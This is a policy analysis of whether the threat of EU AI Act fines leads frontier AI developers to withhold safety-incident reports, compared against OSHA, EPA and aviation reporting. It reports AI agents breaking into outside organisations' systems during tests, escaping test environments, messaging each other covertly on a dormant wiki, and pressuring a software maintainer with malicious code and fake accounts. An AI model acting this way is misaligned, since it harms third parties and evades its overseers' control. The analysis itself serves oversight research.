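A legal duty to report seems to work only if someone checks. Very large plants recorded far more injuries after OSHA imposed fines for bad record-keeping. Michigan employers, who risked little by staying silent, did not report most amputations.

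AI developers must report serious incidents in the EU and, under a 2025 law known as SB 53, in California. New York will also require reports starting in 2027. These duties don't cover many safety problems. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU's definition is based mainly on harm that has occurred. California's definition covers some events before any harm, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but not if this happens in a test meant to provoke it. Lemieux and Abouzeid think that nearly all of the 2026 incidents they examined fall outside California's definition. If they are right, a developer could legally choose not to report most of those incidents to California.

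### Who receives the report

Pilots and controllers reported far more to NASA than they had to the FAA. But polluters reported their own violations to the EPA, which could fine them, and Danish pilots reported to the authority that regulated them. Having a separate body receive reports probably helps when people doubt the enforcer's promises, but it isn't essential if the law makes those promises believable.

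The AI Office receives reports and also investigates. UK AISI and CAISI can't fine anyone, so they are more like NASA, but anonymity would be harder to protect in a confidential scheme for AI. NASA can hide a pilot among many thousands by removing a name. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so a useful description of a model's failure would often reveal whose model it was.

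Having a neutral recipient also does not address concerns about commercial secrecy. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty with no fines for companies, as a case in which fear of exposing intellectual property led to underreporting. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer as saying only that it aims to share relevant information on dangerous models with governments, subject to "considerations around proprietary and sensitive information". Bommasani and colleagues think companies could give governments such information at little risk if the government kept it secure, but companies may not agree.

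People who report also want something to come of it. Pierobon (2026) writes in *Trusting the Process* that voluntary schemes depend on the belief that a report will bring a meaningful response. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* counts about 4,000 safety alerts from the agency's reporting system in its first quarter-century. Regardless of the fines, a developer has little reason to volunteer a report if it expects the AI Office to do nothing with it.

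### What AI policy papers infer from other industries

Bommasani and colleagues propose requiring AI developers to report harmful events and letting users report them voluntarily. They acknowledge that compliance with such requirements is often low, and suggest that reporting systems may work better with "safe harbors or other incentives to report".

They cite two sources for this, both about aviation. One is NASA's paper, which describes the agency's own system and explains why people will report problems if they are protected. NASA is less hopeful about organisations, and warns that they may be tempted to suppress information that makes them look bad or puts them at a competitive disadvantage. The paper therefore supports protecting engineers who report problems, but gives little support for protecting their employers. The state immunity laws for polluters would have been better evidence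 for protecting employers, although the violations that firms disclosed under the EPA's similar offer were mostly missing paperwork.

The historical cases in the California report suggest that some companies stayed silent for a different reason, to protect their sales and probably to keep regulation away. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, and ExxonMobil's scientists predicted global warming accurately, yet both industries told the public that the science was uncertain. The tobacco industry's campaign was under way by 1954, 12 years before its first US regulation, so fear of fines doesn't explain it well. A promise not to fine these companies would hardly have changed their minds. Bommasani and colleagues say they don't assume that AI companies have the same motives.

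Other papers claim more than their evidence supports. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that unless operators, regulators and investigators are separate institutions, incident reporting "tends to be either suppressed by operators or politicised by regulators". But the EPA both investigates and punishes, and thousands of facilities still disclosed violations to it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites EU aviation law as evidence that the law can require people to report incidents and still treat them leniently, and suggests a similar approach for providers of high-risk AI systems. However, the aviation rules protect individuals who report, whereas most AI providers are companies.

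*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough safety documentation reduces a developer's legal liability, based partly on research with judges, lawyers and insurers about nuclear power. This is plausible for a company whose documents show careful work. But regulators most need to hear from companies whose documents describe a serious hazard they did not address, and those companies have the opposite incentive.

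The other industries therefore give some idea of when AI developers would withhold information about safety problems, but not of how much they would withhold. Estimating that would require looking at the developers' own behaviour.

### Signs of suppression among AI developers

A fall in the number of reports would be poor evidence that the threat of enforcement had stopped AI developers from disclosing problems, as it was in the other industries. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that counts of AI incidents also depend on how much AI is in use. Researchers who studied workplace injuries could check employers' logs against hospital records. Public databases of AI incidents are a weaker check, because they rely heavily on news coverage and, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes, lack the investigators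 that aviation has.

The number of reports would also be small. Suppose that all developers together discover about 50 hazards a year and disclose 40% of them. If fear of fines cut that share to 30%, the AI Office would receive 15 reports instead of 20. But even if developers were as candid as before, chance alone would produce a drop of five or more about a quarter of the time.

It would be more informative to look for patterns that fear of the AI Office's fines would produce and other motives mostly wouldn't:

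- A developer tells UK AISI more about a hazard than it tells the AI Office about the same hazard, and the difference grows after August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine.
- Developers keep reporting events that outsiders could discover, but report fewer comparable events inside their own systems. (They may also simply be noticing fewer of them.)
- Compulsory incident reports arrive on time while voluntary accounts of unsolved hazards become rarer or vaguer.
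- After the Commission fines one company, others begin to class more borderline events as too minor to need an update to their Model Reports.
- Government testers find problems that a developer's staff already knew about and its reports left out. UK AISI is well placed to look for these because it records how many tests it ran. In July 2026, for instance, it found unsanctioned actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 runs.
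- Developers test less for hazards they don't know how to fix, or tell staff to keep their doubts out of writing. Fear of lawsuits could have the same effect.
- The Commission promises lower fines to companies that come forward, and they then disclose more serious problems than before. This would be the most persuasive sign, because the promise would leave their trade secrets just as valuable and their legal duties unchanged.

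## What have frontier AI developers told the EU AI Office, and what have they withheld?

The reports that developers send to the AI Office are confidential, so only part of what they have told it is public. Commission officials mention some of the reports to journalists, companies describe some of the same events in blog posts, and journalists add details from anonymous sources. The officials have seen the reports but choose what to reveal. The companies know the most, but they also have the most to lose from a full account. The anonymous claims are the hardest to check, though the Commission later confirmed some of them.

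### The year before enforcement

In the year before August 2026, the Office could engage with developers only informally, as Christoph noted. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) says the Office spent that year helping companies implement the rules, receiving information from them and holding "technical compliance dialogues". What developers told the Office is not public.

Frontier AI developers had published little about how they would report a serious incident. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, looked for reporting procedures at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found no information from any of them. Some may have had procedures they hadn't published, since OpenAI told the institute that it had formal plans for responding to incidents, including some specific to AI safety. Anthropic had promised to notify the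 US government if a model needed stronger safeguards than the company's ordinary standard. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had also agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. By then, all five companies except Meta had signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice and so accepted its reporting deadlines.

On 24 March 2026, an AI Office official said that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming. The official wanted companies to prepare more actively for the rules, even though the Office couldn't yet enforce them. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) summarises these remarks without naming the official or the companies. The official's statement is general and doesn't show how many companies were withholding information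 or what they withheld.

The only document the summary mentions is the compulsory summary of training data. Copyright holders want it because it may reveal whether a developer used their work, but a regulator can learn little from it about whether a model is dangerous. A developer that delays it isn't necessarily hiding a safety problem, or even breaking the law, since older models have until August 2027 to comply. The March statement is therefore better evidence of reluctance to meet the legal minimum than of a lack of candour about hazards.

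### Access to Mythos and to OpenAI's cyber model

In April 2026 Anthropic was letting selected organisations test Claude Mythos, a model that officials feared could help people break into important computer systems. UK AISI had access, but EU bodies did not.

At a European Parliament hearing on 6 May, Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, confirmed that her office had held some discussions with Anthropic but had not obtained access to its Mythos model, according to LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. She also referred to the Office's own "analysis of the model", which had found significant capabilities. The Office must have had some information about Mythos, but it is unclear whether Anthropic supplied it privately or had published it.

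Around the same time, Anthropic declined to meet members of the Parliament and representatives of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to discuss the model's risks, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August. Sharecast News (2026) reports that by 11 May the Commission had held only four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos.

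Anthropic did not clearly break a rule by not giving the Office access to Mythos. The Office could not yet demand access, and a Model Report may not have been due because Anthropic had given the model only to a limited group. Sioli said she hoped the company would have taken every precaution to honour its commitments under the Code if and when it released the model to the general public.

At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing, the company's early-access programme for Mythos. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026), which first reported this, relied on anonymous sources. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed the invitation on 1 July, but said that after a US export ban it had "not yet concretely materialized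 in effective access". The Commission planned to intensify its discussions with the company. No later public statement appears to give a date on which ENISA or the AI Office could use the model. ENISA does not enforce the AI Act, so its access alone would not have let the AI Office run its own tests.

In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model that finds weaknesses in software. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the discussions for the company, made the offer in writing and said that OpenAI had also begun contacting EU member states. Regnier welcomed the company's "transparency and intent to give commission access". OpenAI says that since early May it has worked with EU and national cyber agencies to give them its most advanced cyber models. The offer is on the official record, but the claim that agencies then received models comes from OpenAI.

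Both companies offered access to help European agencies defend their systems. An agency that uses such a model learns a good deal about what the model can do, but not which safety tests it failed or what the developer's staff are worried about.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July

Between 9 and 13 July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

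The next day, Commission officials told reporters that both companies had informed them of the incidents "bilaterally before they become public". This was two days before the Commission gained the power to fine them. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that the officials expected more information from the companies and had not decided whether to follow up formally. The officials were promoting the AI Act at the time and may have wanted to show that it was working. But they had little reason to invent the warnings, and the companies' disclosure is one of the best-supported items in the record.

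A company can brief officials privately without filing a formal incident report. There is evidence that OpenAI did both. Euractiv, a news site that covers EU politics, reported that the company had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also says that OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office, and argues that the Act required it to. The officials' remarks about Anthropic establish only that it briefed the Commission.

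OpenAI may have reported the incident quickly. Reuters reported that on the weekend of 18 and 19 July, OpenAI employees began to see signs that a model had escaped its test environment. If that was when the company learned of its models' involvement, it told the Commission within about three days, which is less than the five days the Code allows for a serious cybersecurity breach. But OpenAI had not yet published the date when it realised its models were responsible.

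Critics found that OpenAI's public account lacked detail. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, compared the 23-page report that Hugging Face published on 27 July with the update that OpenAI added to its blog post a day later. In the update, OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into four accounts on four services, which it did not name but promised to notify. One of the models was an internal prototype, which OpenAI had since deactivated. OpenAI did not say which other models had taken part or when it had understood what was happening.

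The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI had contributed to Hugging Face's report and promised a fuller account after an internal review. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a business association, complained that almost everything known about the incident came from the company responsible for it. Hugging Face's report made that less true. Herbosch notes that by October OpenAI and others had discussed the case extensively.

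These complaints concern what OpenAI told the public, and the company may have told the Commission much more in private. On 6 August, Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told Euronews (2026) that it had "collaborated closely with the European Commission" on implementing the Act. His statement is hard to weigh because a company could truthfully say this after sharing a great deal or very little.

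### The first formal requests for information

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technology, described the AI Office's requests of 24 August in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She would not name the recipients, but confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models.

The questions on safety covered:

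- how developers protect their models, and the buildings and machines that hold them, against theft by people or by AI;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company; and
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

Virkkunen said that not every provider had received a request, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them for months. She did not name them. Her explanation suggests that some companies had answered such questions informally before the Commission could compel them to.

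The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they were complying with copyright rules. Some had not published the training-data summary, and some had not replied to informal questions. Euractiv had earlier reported that many developers had supplied only sketchy information about their data, or none. Virkkunen's remarks confirm on the record part of what the unnamed official had said in March, but they don't show whether the larger companies were the worse offenders.

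Mätzler notes that each document was titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, a company that does not reply can expect a second request, and only after that does it risk a fine for not replying. The AI Office also opened a reporting channel for businesses that build on other companies' models, so it no longer has to rely on the developers alone.

### Incidents that outsiders made public

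On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described an episode from May that OpenAI had not made public. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts by the company's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents had been using the wiki to exchange messages.

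OpenAI confirmed the episode the next day and acknowledged that it had not disclosed it publicly. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports the company's explanation that it had treated the Hugging Face intrusion as a security incident, but the wiki as a case of misalignment (behaviour its developers did not intend) similar to others it had already shared. In effect, OpenAI had classed the wiki episode as a research finding. The article also reports the company's view that it was "past time" to set standards for disclosing such events. Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to examine the decision, so the explanation rests on the company's own account.

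Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before the company said anything in public. That doesn't show whether they knew in July, when OpenAI was briefing the Commission about Hugging Face. If they found out in August, they could not have told the Commission about the wiki in July.

Sources conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki episode to the Commission. Fortune (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* both report that the Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when. Regnier likewise says in The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) that the Commission had received an incident report from the company. But on 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*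 stated that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face hack and not the wiki episode.

A report on the wiki probably existed by 7 September, since more than one outlet described it specifically. It's also possible that Regnier was speaking of the earlier report on Hugging Face and some reporters misunderstood him. If the wiki report did exist, OpenAI may have sent it only in the three days after the researchers published their findings. Unless the date it was sent becomes public, nobody outside the Commission and OpenAI can tell whether the company reported promptly.

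It is also unclear whether the Act required a report. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) compares the episode with the Act's definition of a serious incident. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and a dormant wiki full of agents' messages is hard to describe as serious harm to property. The Commission did not say which provision the report came under. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" and called for laws that would make such incidents public whichever company was responsible.

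Regnier said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that a company had to be precise about the measures it would take. On 11 September he told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, says it is new for the Commission to publicly raise the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

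The same day, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company, but had received no formal report. Euractiv presented this in its headline as a failure to follow the rules, but acknowledged in the article that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. The spokesperson did not accuse OpenAI of a breach.

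On 16 September, OpenAI published further cases of misalignment and announced an internal framework for reporting them faster. Two days later, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Neither Google nor the Commission appears to have said whether Google told the AI Office beforehand.

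| Incident | Who made it public | What the company told the Commission | Source for this |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face (July) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Informed it before announcing its models' role | Commission officials |
| Claude models at three organisations | Anthropic | Informed it before the announcement | Commission officials |
| OpenAI agents on DSEwiki (May) | Outside researchers | Probably sent a report, date unknown | Commission spokesperson, though Euractiv says there was no report |
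| OpenAI agents and RubyGems (May) | Outside researchers | Had sent no formal report by 18 September | Commission spokesperson |
| Gemini model at three companies | Google | Not publicly known | None |

In both cases where the Commission is known to have learned of an incident before the public did, the company later announced its models' role itself. There is no evidence that the Commission had early notice of either incident that outside researchers uncovered. But the table can include only incidents that became public. Developers may have told the Commission about others in confidence, in which case they have been more forthcoming than the table suggests, or they may have hidden others from everyone.

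### Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations that summer. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, repeats these details but notes that The Next Web had not independently verified them.

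Virkkunen spoke about the requests twice that month without naming the companies. On 9 October she told the AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of experts that advises the Commission, that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One question was whether they run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

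The claim that the volunteered documents were insufficient is the most direct evidence that the two companies told the Office less than it wanted to know. It is weaker than the evidence for the July notifications, because no named official has confirmed it. The documents may have been insufficient because the companies left out things they knew, had not yet finished their own investigations, or answered the questions they expected but not the ones the Office went on to ask.

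Anonymous sources later gave Bloomberg some idea of what was missing, saying that the Commission had wanted more detail about the breaches and had asked whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates these requests to October, so they were probably separate from the August ones. Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research.

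Bloomberg, again citing anonymous sources, reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies received from both OpenAI and Anthropic". Both companies had therefore replied, but their replies remained confidential. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against either company.

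## Does fear of enforcement explain what AI developers withheld?

The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, thinks that the threat of penalties discourages disclosure. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* argues that voluntary sharing quickly loses its value when companies worry that what they share could lead to "regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage, or legal liability".

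The Forum also warns that "organizations will rationally limit what they share" if volunteering information can trigger a duty to report. It would rather companies shared near misses voluntarily than reported them under a broad legal duty. The EU's Code of Practice already comes fairly close to that, since it lets developers decide whether to report most near misses. But a developer that volunteers a report sends it to the same office that can follow up with a formal request.

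Only the first of the three fears in the brief is about enforcement. The brief predicts how companies behave but gives no example of one that stayed silent. The members of the group that published it would also benefit from narrower reporting duties, much as Coors stood to benefit from a law protecting audits.

No developer appears to have told the Commission publicly that it withheld information for fear of fines. Developers have a reason not to say so, because the Commission would then ask what they had withheld.

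The behavior of the Frontier Model Forum's members is more informative. During the first year of their March 2025 agreement to share safety information, they shared it only with one another, and the Forum is still exploring how to share with governments. A company worried mainly about its secrets would be unlikely to start with its rivals, so this fits a fear of regulators. However, the agreement protects intellectual property and restricts what recipients may do with the information. Members also get useful warnings from one another in return, while a government may have less to offer.

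### The case for a suppression effect

According to the economic models, fines should discourage voluntary reports most when the hazard breaks no clear rule, and much of what the AI Office wants to know concerns such hazards. AI companies are not promised lower fines for coming forward, so a cautious company lawyer would have good reason to advise answering the Office's questions and volunteering nothing more.

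Some of the developers' behaviour looks like the result of such advice. An AI Office official complained in March 2026 that the larger providers were hesitant to share information. In October, the Office reportedly found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about their agents' intrusions insufficient. In the spring, Anthropic let a British body, which cannot fine anyone, test a model that the AI Office could not use.

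The official's remark about larger providers supports this case less than it seems to. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, and one with a turnover of €50 million could face a fine of €15 million. The larger company's fine would be 40 times as big, but it would take 3% of a year's turnover, compared with 30% for the smaller company. If the danger to a company's survival matters most, small providers should have withheld more than large ones.

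### Who got to test Mythos

If developers withhold information because they fear fines, they should be more open with UK AISI, which cannot fine them, than with the AI Office. Anthropic was more open with UK AISI in April 2026. The institute tested Mythos Preview, the first version of the model, and published the results. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, which it did in three of ten attempts.

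The AI Office was in regular contact with Anthropic under the Code of Practice. But according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, the question of whether the Office had access to Mythos "went unanswered". The Office's director confirmed in May that it did not have access.

The two bodies differ in technical capacity as well as in their power to fine. UK AISI has £100 million in public funding and over 100 technical staff, and had already tested at least 16 models. The AI Office has more than 125 staff and its own safety unit, but as recently as autumn 2025 it was struggling to recruit and had not filled important leadership posts. The Decoder blames the EU's lack of access on this shortage of technical capacity rather than on Anthropic being unwilling to cooperate. The Office also had little legal basis for demanding access. Laura Caroli, a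 researcher who helped draft the AI Act, said the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not put the model on the market.

Other European agencies provide a better comparison, because they can't fine Anthropic under the AI Act either. Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in April. Only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos, and it had not been able to test the model. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had no access at the time. Anthropic might have expected these agencies to pass their findings to the Commission, but a simpler explanation is that it had an established relationship with UK AISI and not with them.

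By September, UK AISI had lost its advantage. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving it to the institute first, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The FT called this the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. ENISA began testing the older Mythos 5 the same month.

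| Body | Can it fine Anthropic under the AI Act? | Mythos Preview (April) | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | No | Tested it | Tested it | No access before release |
| ENISA | No | No access | Began testing in September | No access at that point |
| AI Office | Yes, as part of the Commission | No access by 6 May | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |

Anthropic did give Mythos 5.1 to comparable organisations in the United States. Fear of the AI Act's fines can't explain why it treated British and American testers differently, since neither group can impose them. Anthropic had not explained the decision when ITPro asked about it for *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Its launch announcement said it was working with the US government to give more partners access (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review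 before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Later in September, the White House asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them.

Giving information to the American government can also harm a developer. CAISI, the US testing centre, cannot fine developers, but its staff have been reporting informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). In June, the US government imposed export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, which cut off the company's foreign users. ITPro reports that Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access to get the restrictions lifted.

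So Anthropic gave more access to the government that had just shown it could shut down part of its business. The company behaved like the polluters who reported more of their own violations where inspectors visited often. A threat can make a company more open if cooperating would remove the threat, but the AI Act doesn't say how much a company would gain by being candid.

The April comparison therefore weakly supports the claim that fear of enforcement suppresses disclosure, but the September comparison is evidence against fear as an explanation for who gets access to models. Access is also only part of candour, because testers can use it to discover what a model does but not which of the developer's own experiments went wrong.

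### Before and after 2 August

Every developer knew in advance that the Commission could impose fines from 2 August 2026. If they feared fines, we would expect them to disclose less voluntarily after that date, and probably in the months before it too, because they couldn't take back what they had already told the AI Office.

Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their models' intrusions in July, before announcing them. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because the companies risked little by telling officials, who would soon have read most of what they said in the news. Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion into its own systems and might have traced it to OpenAI, and Anthropic published its account within weeks at most.

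Outside researchers uncovered the other two cases in September. OpenAI probably filed a report about the German wiki, but it had sent no formal report about RubyGems by 18 September. There were therefore two notifications before the deadline, and one probable report and one missing report after it. But even if timing made no difference, a single missing report among the four would have a 50% chance of falling after the deadline.

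It is unclear whether the missing report belongs there. Both episodes took place in May, so if OpenAI knew about them then, its silence began before the Commission could fine anyone. If it found out only in August or September, it had nothing to disclose earlier.

The AI Office's complaint about insufficient documents also came after August, but it is weak evidence that companies had become less candid. The Office couldn't make formal requests before then, so it had less reason to judge whether an informal answer was good enough. It also had more to ask about after a summer of break-ins. A company could have been as forthcoming in October as in June and satisfied the Office only in June.

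Some developers disclosed more after the deadline. ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, and OpenAI published further cases of misalignment on 16 September. By then, however, outside researchers were finding incidents themselves, which gave OpenAI more reason to publish what it knew before someone else did. The increase may therefore reflect a higher chance of being found out rather than a lack of fear of enforcement.

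The evidence fits neither a sharp fall in disclosure nor steady candour. Fear of enforcement could easily have reduced disclosure modestly without showing up in so few cases, particularly since saying too much and ignoring a duty to report both became riskier on the same date.

### Two companies under the same law

OpenAI and Anthropic have the same duties under the Code of Practice and face the same scale of fines. If fear of fines were the main influence on what they shared, the two companies would probably behave alike, or the one with more to hide would be more guarded in all its dealings.

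OpenAI was more open than Anthropic about access to its models for most of 2026. In May, it offered the Commission GPT-5.5-Cyber while the Commission was still asking Anthropic for Mythos. It also let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release, at about the time Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute.

OpenAI seems to have been less open about incidents. Anthropic itself announced that its models had intruded into three organisations, whereas OpenAI confirmed the wiki episode only after outsiders had made it public. So neither company was consistently more secretive than the other.

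The models also differed. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview dangerous enough to restrict it to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations. Giving another body access to such a model carries security risks that offering a specialised defensive tool may not. Only Anthropic is known to have had its models placed under export restrictions in June, which may also have made it more careful about sharing them abroad.

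The difference between the companies narrowed in late September. On the 22nd, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Reports then suggested that UK AISI would not get access to any of them (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). In October, the American government reportedly dropped its objection to early British testing (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

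This comparison can't rule out that fear of fines reduces disclosure. If that fear made every developer withhold a tenth of what it would otherwise disclose, OpenAI and Anthropic could still differ widely for other reasons, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the reduction they shared. The comparison does show that the two companies had a lot of room to choose what to disclose, even though both were exposed to the AI Act's fines.

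### What companies told the public and outside testers

A company that feared only the AI Office would speak more freely to people with no power over it. But comparing what a company tells the public with what it tells the Office is a poor test of this, because the Office can read whatever the company publishes. Fear of fines would make a developer cautious in both, as would fear of lawsuits, lost customers and embarrassment.

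OpenAI's first detailed public update on the Hugging Face intrusion was short, and the company said nothing publicly about the wiki for months. Either motive could explain this.

Independent testers are a better comparison, because a developer can speak to them in private and often has no legal duty to help them. But they also publish their findings. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests of the model with its cyber classifiers (filters that block unsanctioned attacks) switched off. In simulations, the model attempted such attacks more often than two of OpenAI's earlier models did.

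UK AISI published this on 28 September, eight weeks after the Commission gained the power to fine OpenAI. A company mainly concerned with keeping bad news from the AI Office would have hesitated to let a government body look for it and publish the findings. UK AISI continued to test OpenAI's models afterwards, which suggests that OpenAI continued to cooperate. In December the institute's cyber team published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), also based on tests with the safeguards off.

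But EU law gives developers a reason to allow such tests. The Code asks signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test each new frontier model unless it is about as safe as an existing one, or safer. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that the Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days and, where security permits, versions of the model with few safeguards. By letting UK AISI test its model, OpenAI could show the AI Office that it was keeping its commitments. Enforcement may therefore have encouraged this disclosure, as it did when OSHA fined employers for incomplete injury logs.

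Anthropic has also published unflattering material. In September it reviewed four incidents in which Claude models had reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests. In October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during a UK AISI evaluation in July. According to AISI (2026), the model had submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the software's maintainer. But UK AISI had already made that incident public, and explaining a known incident is less risky than revealing a new one.

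The most useful comparison would be between what a developer tells a tester in confidence and what it tells the AI Office about the same hazard, but nobody has published both.

### OpenAI, METR and the three dismissed researchers

OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to independently audit the Hugging Face intrusion. METR has no legal power over OpenAI. METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

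Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). In a joint letter, the three denied doing anything wrong in their dealings with METR. They worried that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

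OpenAI disputes this account. According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face investigation. It hasn't said publicly what each researcher did.

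OpenAI may also have dismissed the three for different reasons. Wang said that OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruitment work and failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them outside the company. He believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

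Even if Korbak's account is right, it is weak evidence that OpenAI feared the AI Office. In its simplest form, the suppression claim predicts that a company will speak freely to an evaluator that can't punish it. METR can't punish OpenAI, yet by Korbak's account OpenAI dismissed someone over how he spoke to METR. The company could have been worried about secrets, security or its reputation. Fear of the AI Office could still have played a part, because METR publishes its findings and the AI Office had begun asking developers in August how much access they gave outside evaluators. But no public evidence connects the dismissals with the EU.

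The dismissals could still affect what the AI Office learns, because the three researchers said they had made colleagues afraid to speak up. If the researchers are right, engineers may write fewer frank memos and tell outside auditors less. OpenAI's managers would then have less to pass on, whether or not they wanted to hide anything. To the AI Office, this would look like a company withholding information for fear of a fine, when in fact its staff feared for their jobs. The American airlines' reporting programmes that lapsed over disputes about discipline had a similar problem, which the FAA's promise to waive its own penalties did not solve.

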